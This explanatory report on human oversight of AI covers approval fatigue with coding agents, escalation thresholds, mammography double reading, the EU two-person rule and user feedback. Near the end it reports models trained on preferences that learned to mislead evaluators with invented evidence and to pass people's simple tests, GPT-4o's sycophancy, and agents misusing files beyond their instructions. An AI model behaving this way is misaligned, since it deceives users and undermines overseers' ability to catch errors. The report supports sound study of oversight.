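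All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt this. The car had correctly stopped, but it moved off after a human assistant gave it the wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet explained the mistake, so the case is not evidence that the assistant was overworked or had too many cars to serve.

The car might not have done better without a person to ask. Austin's school district had reported several other cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, and a month earlier the company had recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

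## Which cases reach a person, and how carefully they are read

The Waymo car in Austin escalated the right case but got the wrong answer. Escalation prevents harm only if the machine passes a dangerous action to a person and the person then refuses it:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share the machine escalates × share of those the person refuses

If a machine escalates 90% of the dangerous actions to a person and the person refuses half of these, the system stops 45% of the dangerous actions. An organisation can easily make the machine escalate more, but the extra requests may make the person less careful.

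### Setting the threshold

In a typical approval system for AI agents, a program gives each proposed action a risk score, for example from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run at once, and the others wait until a person approves or refuses them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes such a system for coding agents, in which fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest.

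Suppose the retailer's checker gives each refund decision a score instead of a verdict. At a threshold of 50, it performs like the checker described earlier, which flagged 65 claims a day. The figures in the other rows are invented.

| Threshold | Claims sent to a clerk | Wrong decisions among them | Wrong decisions no one reviews | Clerk time at 3 minutes a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 25 | 10 | 10 | 1.25 hours |
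| 50 | 65 | 16 | 4 | 3.25 hours |
| 20 | 250 | 19 | 1 | 12.5 hours |
| 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 50 hours |

Each reduction in the threshold requires more extra reviews per additional wrong decision that a clerk sees than the one before. Going from 80 to 50 takes about 7 extra reviews for each one, going from 50 to 20 takes about 62, and finding the last wrong decision takes 750.

Like the best aggregation rule, the best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Turan assigns a penalty of 1 to escalating an action to a person and 50 to running an action that should be blocked. If an action is either harmless or should be blocked, escalating it then has the lower expected penalty whenever the chance that it should be blocked is above 2%. In Turan's test on 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult, the language model could avoid all misses only by also escalating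 nearly every safe action.

Reviewers may also disagree about what is dangerous. When Turan had language models play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, the cautious one labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87. Human reviewers might differ less, but if they disagree about which actions need approval, no threshold will suit them all.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

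The cost calculation assumes that the person always decides correctly. Turan also simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after a certain number of requests:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action when it is the nth request, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests, half of those around the 50th, and 20% of those from the 65th onwards.

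| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety follows an inverted U as the system escalates more requests. It rises at first because fewer dangerous actions run without review, then falls because harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before some of the dangerous ones arrive.

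This result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve, was the only person to label the 125 actions, and says the inverted U follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers with rest. About two thirds of the test actions count as dangerous, because Turan includes those that merely need approval, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary work.

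The order of the requests also matters. In this model, even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of dangerous actions, so adding low-risk requests to the end of a queue cannot increase the number missed. Low-risk requests do harm only when they come before dangerous ones. A clerk with a day's refund claims to review could therefore start with the riskiest. This is harder with an agent that stops for an answer before each step, because its next request does not exist yet.

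### How well people judge agents' actions

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has tested people for approval fatigue. During coding sessions, 1,053 paid testers each received one dangerous command presented as a routine request. According to the website Hyrax, they stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

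The decline supports Turan's assumption that reviewers get worse as requests pile up. But Turan's reviewer starts at 100%, whereas these testers started at about 17%, so even when rested they would approve most dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own files, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making automatic screening the default for many customers.

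Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied everyday tasks instead. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the task required. One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only the cases that a language model passed to them. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

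| | Approve every action | Automatic screening | Users' own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the system asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than those who had to approve each action. The 14.5-point gap between rule-writing and automatic screening was not statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

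Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left those decisions until the action came up, and people themselves approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group. For private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". A "never" rule would have blocked two unrequested actions without affecting the task, though participants could not have known this when they set the rule. The experiment does not explain why people who had written rules approved more.

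The screening model had sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, so a person approved every one that ran in that group. Reducing the requests from 18 to 10 did not make people noticeably more careful. However, a session with about two minutes of decisions is probably too short to cause much fatigue, and no one's real money or data was at risk.

Reviewing finished work is also difficult, even for people who try. In Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues' *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. Some of the agent's programs contained a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, although in 65 cases they did more than the required check.

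Many of the extra checks could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 of the 71 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise what it meant.

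Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience was a better guide, as advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though each group had only six or seven people.

A better display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new Microsoft interface for checking a web-search agent's answers. The interface lists the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and links each to the evidence. Twelve people judged some answers with the old interface and some with the new one.

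| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no meaningful effect on accuracy, though their study was small and could have missed a moderate one. The new interface put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent classed as met, even if the agent was wrong. These ticks may have contributed to the false confidence.

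### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 47.7% of the 107 people who answered questions about permissions said they read requests carefully. About a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. About a third also said they had become less careful over time. People tend to overstate their own care, so they may read requests less carefully than these answers suggest.

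Over three quarters of practitioners said they look more closely when an agent's request involves writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is sensible if they can recognise risky requests, but a dangerous command can look routine.

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions and, in Baum and Laux's terms, change from a gate to a switch. Blockchain News reports from an Anthropic study that new users let Claude Code run without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

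More interruptions may not mean better oversight, because a user who has turned approval off can no longer stop the agent by refusing a request. The study counted interruptions but did not measure how many harmful actions they prevented. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, adds that Claude Code asks users to approve every action by default, so part of the change may simply reflect users adjusting the settings to their preferences.

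Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, examined 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including actual losses and weaknesses that had not yet caused harm. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval request did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it can authorise anything the script contains. Of the reports that showed whether users could recover from the harm, 40% described a permanent loss, either total or partial.

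People are more likely to report a deleted hard drive than a session in which nothing went wrong, so these figures cannot show how often agents damage files. Poor review was a less common cause than failures in the software that runs the agent and enforces its limits, which contributed to 218 reports. Mistakes by the model contributed to 168.

### Remedies for overloaded reviewers

The most direct remedy is to send people fewer requests. Anthropic's automatic screener blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test where people stopped 13.6%. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that the screener missed 17% of real cases of agents overstepping their instructions in another Anthropic test, and that it wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary use. Anthropic still warns against using it in place of careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

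Letting a person overrule the screener could lose much of this benefit. If the screener escalated 89% of dangerous commands to people who refused only 13.6% of those, the system would stop 12% of dangerous commands. People might read a few flagged requests more carefully than a long stream of routine ones. The results from Yan's screening group offer little support for this, but the requests in that experiment carried no warning that the screener had found a problem.

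Clearer requests could help with commands whose effects are hard to see. Evidence from the Microsoft interface shows that extra explanation can save time, but not that it keeps reviewers from missing errors. An organisation should therefore measure how many errors reviewers find with a new display, instead of asking them how well they understand it.

A person can also approve an agent's plan once instead of approving each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single requests, according to Hyrax. Users may read plans more carefully, but they may also reject safe plans because they want the work done differently. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite research in which being involved in planning did not lead users to trust an agent appropriately. An agent can also depart from its approved plan, which a separate check would have to detect. None of these studies tested whether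 approving plans stops more harmful actions than approving steps.

In a random audit, a person reviews a sample of the actions that scored below the threshold. This can reveal errors that the machine would never escalate, but it finds them slowly when they are rare. At a threshold of 50, the retailer passes 935 claims a day without review, 4 of them wrongly. A clerk who checked 50 of these at random each day would find a wrong one about every five days. These studies did not test random audits of agents' actions.

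An organisation can also plant harmless test cases that look dangerous and tell reviewers which ones they missed. Anthropic's experiment shows that such cases can measure reviewers' performance, but the evidence that feedback improves it is weaker. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. They had also had more practice by then, so feedback may not explain the whole gain.

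The effect of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. If the pattern holds, an organisation would have to plant test cases often, which would add to the workload it is trying to reduce.

Mitchell and colleagues propose, but do not test, other measures for tired overseers, including rotating staff, training them to recognise fatigue and making them pause at important decisions. Another option is to add a second reviewer, but that person may not read the case carefully.

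Making actions reversible reduces the need to judge them in advance. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. It also records the state of the files after each command, so the agent can see what changed and undo it. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden damage. In 112 routine tasks, they succeeded as often as before, about 99% of the time, with fewer interruptions for the user.

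In the other three tasks, the harmful changes looked to the agent like part of the job. The file system kept them out of the real files, but a person still had to notice them in the final review. Restoring files also cannot make a password secret again once an agent has read it, so the system still asks the user before the agent opens sensitive files.

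## Several people supervising one machine

A second reviewer can catch mistakes that the first overlooks, unless both overlook the same ones. In the console arrangement, where several people supervise one AI system, whether they overlook the same mistakes depends largely on how they divide the work. There are four common ways to divide it.

| Division of work | Independence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
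| Two people judge each case separately, then compare | High, if neither sees the other's verdict first | Each person has a verdict on record |
| A second person checks the first | Lower, because the second person knows or can guess the first verdict | Each may rely on the other to be careful |
| People have separate roles | They look at different evidence, but nobody repeats another's work | Clear for each task, unclear for anything that falls between tasks |
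| A third person settles disputes | Depends on whether the third person sees the earlier verdicts | One person decides the disputed cases, but nobody reconsiders the agreed ones |

Gaube and colleagues illustrate separate roles with an AI system that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, while a safety officer watches for a gradual change in the system's accuracy.

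The divisions also differ in how much work they need. Suppose clerks check the 1,000 refund decisions that the retailer's agents make each day, and each clerk is as accurate as the checker described earlier, catching 80% of the 20 wrong decisions and flagging 5% of the right ones. If the clerks err independently, the results are as follows.

| Division of work | Readings per day | Misses | False alarms |
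|---|---|---|---|
| One clerk alone | 1,000 | 4 | 49 |
| A second clerk rereads what the first flagged | 1,065 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| A second clerk rereads what the first passed | 1,935 | 0.8 | 96 |
| Two clerks read everything and a third settles disagreements | 2,100 | 2.1 | 7 |

Rereading the flagged decisions takes little work and removes most false alarms, but it cannot catch a wrong decision that the first clerk passed. Using a third clerk only when the first two disagree gives the same result as a majority vote among three clerks, with 900 fewer readings. But the third clerk never sees a wrong decision that the first two both passed.

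A clerk who receives only passed decisions knows that a colleague found nothing wrong with them. If the second clerk accepted that verdict without checking half the time, misses in the third row would rise from 0.8 to 2.4 a day. The retailer could hide the first verdicts and mix in some flagged decisions, but this would require more readings.

### Double reading of mammograms

Breast cancer screening uses separate judgments on a large scale. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias in the Radiological Interpretation of Breast Cancer Imaging*. In Germany, the two radiologists read independently, and a consensus conference or an arbiter may then consider the case, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes.

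Double reading still misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. This figure includes no comparison with single reading, so it does not show how much the second reader adds. Radiologists are scarce and most mammograms show no sign of cancer, so screening programmes have a strong reason to ask which scans need two readers.

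A Swedish trial used AI to make that choice. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, describe how the trial, known as MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, the reading went as follows:

1. The AI system gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of examinations fell into each band.
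2. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the system also marked suspicious areas, but it hid these marks until the radiologist had finished a first reading and turned them on.
4. A radiologist could recall the woman for further tests, clear her, or refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

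Radiologists were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. A software failure left 342 examinations without a score, and these received standard double reading.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The researchers counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled screening. The table combines their results with Hernström and colleagues' figures and the interval cancer counts in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

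| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers per woman screened with 44% fewer readings, and false alarms were about as common in both groups. The evidence on missed cancers is less clear. The drop from 93 interval cancers to 82 was not statistically significant, although Lund University announced "Fewer missed cancer cases". The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so they could conclude that AI-supported reading was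 not unacceptably worse on this measure.

Screening found a significantly larger share of the cancers in the AI group. This was mainly because radiologists detected 76 more cancers in that group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. In total, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the groups' true numbers similar. Chance may explain part of the gap. AI-supported reading may also have found some cancers that would otherwise have been diagnosed after the two years, and others that would never have caused harm.

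Hernström and colleagues' results suggest that many of the extra cancers mattered. Fifty-three of the 76 were invasive, and the increase consisted mainly of small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not invaded the surrounding tissue. About half of those were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade. But in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers.

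MASAI supports concentrating second readings on high-risk cases when a well-tested AI system selects them. The researchers removed the second reader from most examinations and gave the remaining readers AI support, so the trial cannot separate the two effects or show that a second radiologist is useless. The results may depend on the setting, since all the mammograms came from one manufacturer's machines and most of the 16 radiologists read more than 5,000 examinations a year.

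Another Swedish team, led by Karin Dembrower, used AI as an additional reader instead. In their ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI system's result. A case went to the consensus conference if its AI score was high enough, even if neither radiologist had selected it. The trade publication AuntMinnie reports that the team found one radiologist plus AI did about as well as two radiologists, with fewer false alarms overall.

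### The EU's two-person rule

The AI Act requires a second person in one situation. Under Article 14(5), an organisation using a high-risk system for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, may not act on a match until at least two people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, also requires them to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

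The two-person requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these fields could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so the exception may remove the second check where a mistake would be especially serious.

The two-person rule will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. Most of the Act applies from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, reproduced in the institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the obligations for high-risk systems.

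Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, criticised an earlier draft of the rule for not explaining why biometric matches need two people. The final Act justifies the requirement in *Recital 73* (an explanatory note, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) on the grounds that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for the person concerned. Mistakes by many other high-risk systems can also have significant consequences, so this reason only partly answers the criticism.

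Laux also argued that if lawmakers wanted more accurate decisions, they should have required a third person, because two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy by pooling their judgments. This is a good objection if the aim is a majority vote, which two people cannot produce when they disagree. But the rule requires both people to confirm a match, so either can reject it. If each person independently confirms 10% of false matches and 95% of true ones, both will confirm only 1% of the false matches and about 90% of the true ones. Requiring two people can therefore prevent many wrongful actions, but it also leads to more correct matches being rejected.

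This benefit depends on the word "separately", which was not in the draft. The explanatory note allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, and it suggests that automatically recording both verifications in the system's logs could be enough. But even if the logs show that two people clicked "confirm", the second may have agreed with the first without examining the faces. An organisation that wants two independent judgments could hide the first person's answer until the second has recorded their own.

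### Designing oversight around distrust

Laux argues more broadly that organisations should design oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. Some lack the skill to judge the system. Others have poor incentives, for example because they are bored or short of time, or because they are auditors hoping for more work from the company they audit.

Democracies face a similar problem with officials, and they limit the damage through elections, courts and separate powers. Laux borrows the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's idea that such safeguards build distrust into institutions and so give citizens a good reason to trust them. Juries are one example. Laux quotes John Braithwaite, who writes that appointing 12 jurors instead of one builds in "distrust that some jurors are corruptible".

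Laux adapts this idea into six principles for overseeing AI, intended mainly for public bodies.

| Principle | What it means for oversight | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | The organisation explains why it uses the system and shows that its overseers can do their job | Tests are harder to design for fairness than for safety |
| Periodic mandates | Auditors rotate, so they depend less on one client | Rotation can cost them experience |
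| Collective decisions | Several people decide, so one person's bad motives do less damage | Groups can amplify errors |
| Limited powers | Oversight bodies check one another | Power may move to a less competent body |
| Accountability | People can appeal against decisions or hold careless overseers liable | People need enough information to know what went wrong |
| Transparency | The organisation publishes how oversight works and how well overseers perform | The public must be able to understand the information |

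Moderators at Meta decide whether to remove some posts from its platforms, and a separate Oversight Board hears appeals in panels of five. In 2022, the board restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed. Such a review can correct a decision only after it has taken effect.

Laux expects the principles to improve overseers' incentives more reliably than their competence. A second clerk makes it harder for a dishonest colleague to approve a friend's refund, because both would have to agree to it. But the second clerk may be no better than the first at spotting a forged receipt. An organisation should therefore know whether it wants a second person to deter dishonesty or to catch mistakes.

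The argument is theoretical, and Laux did not test whether organisations that follow the principles prevent more harm. But the principle of justification requires evidence, and MASAI provides one example of such evidence. Its researchers compared the results of whole arrangements of people and machines, which is more informative than describing who is responsible for what.

### Two people sharing a robot fleet

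Extra people can also help run a fleet of machines if there is enough useful work for them. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010) tested this in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out* by having 16 people work alone and 32 work in pairs, using simulated robots to search for explosives. They compared the results after 20 minutes.

In one version of the task, six robots looked for bombs inside five buildings. The other version added eight robots that searched for 65 mines outdoors. The two members of each pair saw the same map and could send each other messages.

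| | One person | A pair, in total |
|---|---|---|
| Bombs found in the version without mines | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Mines found in the version with mines | 28.0 | 30.5 |

Two people found only about 9% more mines than one. Whetten and colleagues think the task became harder as it went on, because most of the mines lay around the buildings' entrances and the rest were scattered. They call this task diffusion. The bomb search had a different limit, which they call task saturation. There were only five buildings to search, so controlling more robots did not speed up the work much.

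Something similar to task diffusion could happen when one clerk rereads another's work. If the first clerk has already caught the obvious errors, the second will find fewer per hour, even with equal effort and skill. Counting the errors each clerk finds would then make the second look less careful.

Sharing the fleet made the work easier. In the version with mines, people in pairs reported 27% less time pressure than those working alone. Each of them also answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander, a side task that did not affect the score. But each controlled at least 35% fewer robots. The experiment can't rule out that people in pairs simply made less effort, which could also explain why they controlled fewer robots and felt less pressure. However, the extra answers suggest that they had spare attention and used at least some of it.

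In many pairs, one person concentrated on mines and the other on bombs, although nobody had assigned these roles. On average, the partner who found more mines found 26 and the other found four. Pairs that divided the mine-searching robots more unequally found more mines (correlation 0.89), but dividing the bomb-searching robots unequally made no difference. Specialising may have helped pairs find mines, or better-organised pairs may have been more likely to specialise. Researchers would have to assign the roles at random to distinguish between these explanations.

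Whetten and colleagues then simulated the effect of leaving a supervisor with spare attention. In their model, a robot's performance rises while a person attends to it and falls while the person is elsewhere. A person who could keep ten robots above the minimum standard achieved more in total with five, because there was time to help each robot before its performance fell to the minimum. Two people with five robots each also outperformed one person with ten, even after the researchers deducted 20% to account for communication.

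The best number of robots depends on the model's assumptions, one of which is that more attention from the operator helps. More attention could do harm in the robot swarms described earlier, where frequent commands scattered the group. The simulation still gives a reason not to staff a control room for the maximum fan-out. A company with ten robots would have to decide whether the better performance is worth a second salary.

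### Why a second person may add little

Whetten and colleagues cite a formula from the psychologist Ivan Steiner, in which a group's actual productivity equals its potential productivity minus the losses from a faulty process. When a group supervises an AI system, these losses can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

One problem with having several supervisors is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when others share the task. Suppose two clerks at a retailer read every refund decision the machine makes, and either can block it. If each independently catches 80% of wrong decisions, together they catch 96%. If each relaxes and catches only 70%, together they catch 91%. Each clerk's rate would have to fall to about 55% before the pair did no better than one clerk who catches 80%. A second clerk therefore still helps when loafing is moderate, but the loafing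 wastes part of the money spent on that clerk. To detect it, the retailer would need to record each clerk's verdict separately and test both clerks with cases whose correct answers are known, because a record of joint decisions would not show who missed what.

Deference is a different problem, because a clerk may work hard and still give way to a colleague. A junior clerk who sees that a manager has approved a claim has reason to think it is in order, and may also be afraid to object. If the junior clerk records a verdict first, the manager's approval cannot influence it, but the fear of contradicting a superior remains. The Swedish screening studies guarded against deference to a machine in a similar way, by delaying or hiding the AI system's findings. Both studies tested a whole procedure, so they do not show how much this precaution contributed.

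Discussing a case can help if people know different things, but Laux warns that groups may also become more extreme or amplify their members' errors. They can fall into a cascade, with each person following those who spoke earlier. Discussion may also dwell on what everyone already knows. Three clerks might spend ten minutes on a receipt they have all seen, while one of them never mentions that the shop named on it closed last year. Asking each clerk to write down a verdict and reasons before the meeting would make such a detail harder to overlook. Readers in MASAI formed their own view before referring a case to the consensus meeting, which is a similar safeguard.

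Work can be missed at a handover without anyone noticing. An evening clerk might hold a claim while waiting for the shop to call back, and the morning clerk might assume that someone else is dealing with it. Giving every open case a named owner, who remains responsible until someone else accepts it, would close this gap. Two people working at the same time can also undo each other's decisions. In Whetten and colleagues' experiment, a robot that received conflicting orders followed the latest one. An AI system that handles payments or medicines would need a safer rule, such as holding the action until the two people agree.

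Finally, several people may look at the same misleading display. Sánchez reviewed studies in which radiologists' accuracy fell sharply when an AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. In another study, wrong advice misled even doctors who had been trained to use AI, so training alone may not be enough. Sánchez cautions that this evidence comes from single studies or weakly designed ones and does not establish the size of the effect.

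If the AI system in an arrangement like MASAI's gives a low score to a scan that shows cancer, only one radiologist reads the scan, and that radiologist sees the misleading score. The trial's overall results suggest that the benefits of AI support outweighed such cases, but they do not show how often these occurred. A screening programme could find out by giving a random sample of low-score scans to a second radiologist who cannot see the score. ScreenTrustCAD's design avoids the problem but still needs two radiologists for every scan.

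## Users as overseers: ratings, votes and reports

Radiologists and clerks check an AI system as part of their job, while users judge it in the middle of doing something else, often with a single click. What happens to a user's judgment depends on the channel they use.

| Channel | Who responds | What they see | Who reads the result | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Any user who chooses to click | One answer, in their own conversation | The company, mainly as totals | Training, and decisions about releases |
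| Choice between two answers | Users or paid raters who receive a pair | Two answers to the same prompt | The company, which may use the choices to train a reward model | Training, and decisions about releases |
| Report of harm | People who notice a harm and know where to report it | The harm, but not always the conversation behind it | Staff, if the company has given someone the job | One case, or the whole system if staff act |
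| Public leaderboard vote | Any visitor to the site | Two answers from unnamed models | The site's operator, AI companies and the public | A model's rank, and which version a company releases |

A report can explain what went wrong. A thumbs-down cannot, and may mean that the answer was false, rude or simply unwelcome.

### How clicks train a model

People cannot judge every answer that a model writes during training, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, describe the usual formula, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, and

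chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, the chance that a person prefers A is 50%. If 60% of people prefer A, its score must be about 0.4 higher than B's. The reward model learns scores that fit a large number of such choices, and can then score answers that nobody has rated. The AI system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

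Careless clicks do limited damage. If 80% of attentive users prefer the better answer and 30% of all users click at random, the better answer still gets 71% of the votes. Mistakes that many users share are more serious. Suppose 60% of the retailer's customers prefer a chatbot answer that wrongly promises a refund after the deadline. The reward model will score the false promise higher, and collecting more clicks won't correct the error. If the chatbot were trained only to maximize this score, it would learn to make the promise to everyone, including the 40% who preferred the truth.

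### Training that made errors harder to spot

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training on human preferences has this effect. The experiment is now dated, since it used two models with only 7 billion parameters each. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs.

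The researchers trained the first model with two reward models, one that had learned from people's ratings of similar answers and one that had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site now called Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests. Then 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after the training.

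| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | People's error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs people accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

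The outputs were hardly more correct than before training, but people approved them more often, including more of the wrong ones. When the reward model had learned from ratings of similar answers, people judged the trained model's answers correctly less than half the time, so a majority vote among them would probably have been right even less often. The first model had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The second wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed people's simple tests but failed others.

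People with more time might have caught more errors, although many users are also in a hurry. In one later study of a different kind, the green ticks in Microsoft's interface for checking a web-search agent may have given people false confidence in wrong answers. The best-known case from a widely used product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

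OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. It made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

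OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Because OpenAI made several changes at once, the case does not prove that the clicks alone caused the sycophancy.

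The update then passed through OpenAI's usual checks before release:

- Automated evaluations of skills and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.
- Safety evaluations concentrated on harm by malicious users and on high-stakes topics such as suicide and health.
- Expert testers talked to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy.
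- In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users, people seemed to like it.

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone. It released the update because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B test was a poor check for flattery because it measured some of the same reactions that the new training signal rewarded. A model that had learned to get thumbs-up clicks by flattering people would also tend to do well in a test that counted those clicks.

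According to the article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, users complained after the release that the model was fawning. Users had therefore helped both to cause the problem and to expose it. One flattering answer can be pleasant, but the pattern becomes obvious only over many conversations or when people compare their experiences. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

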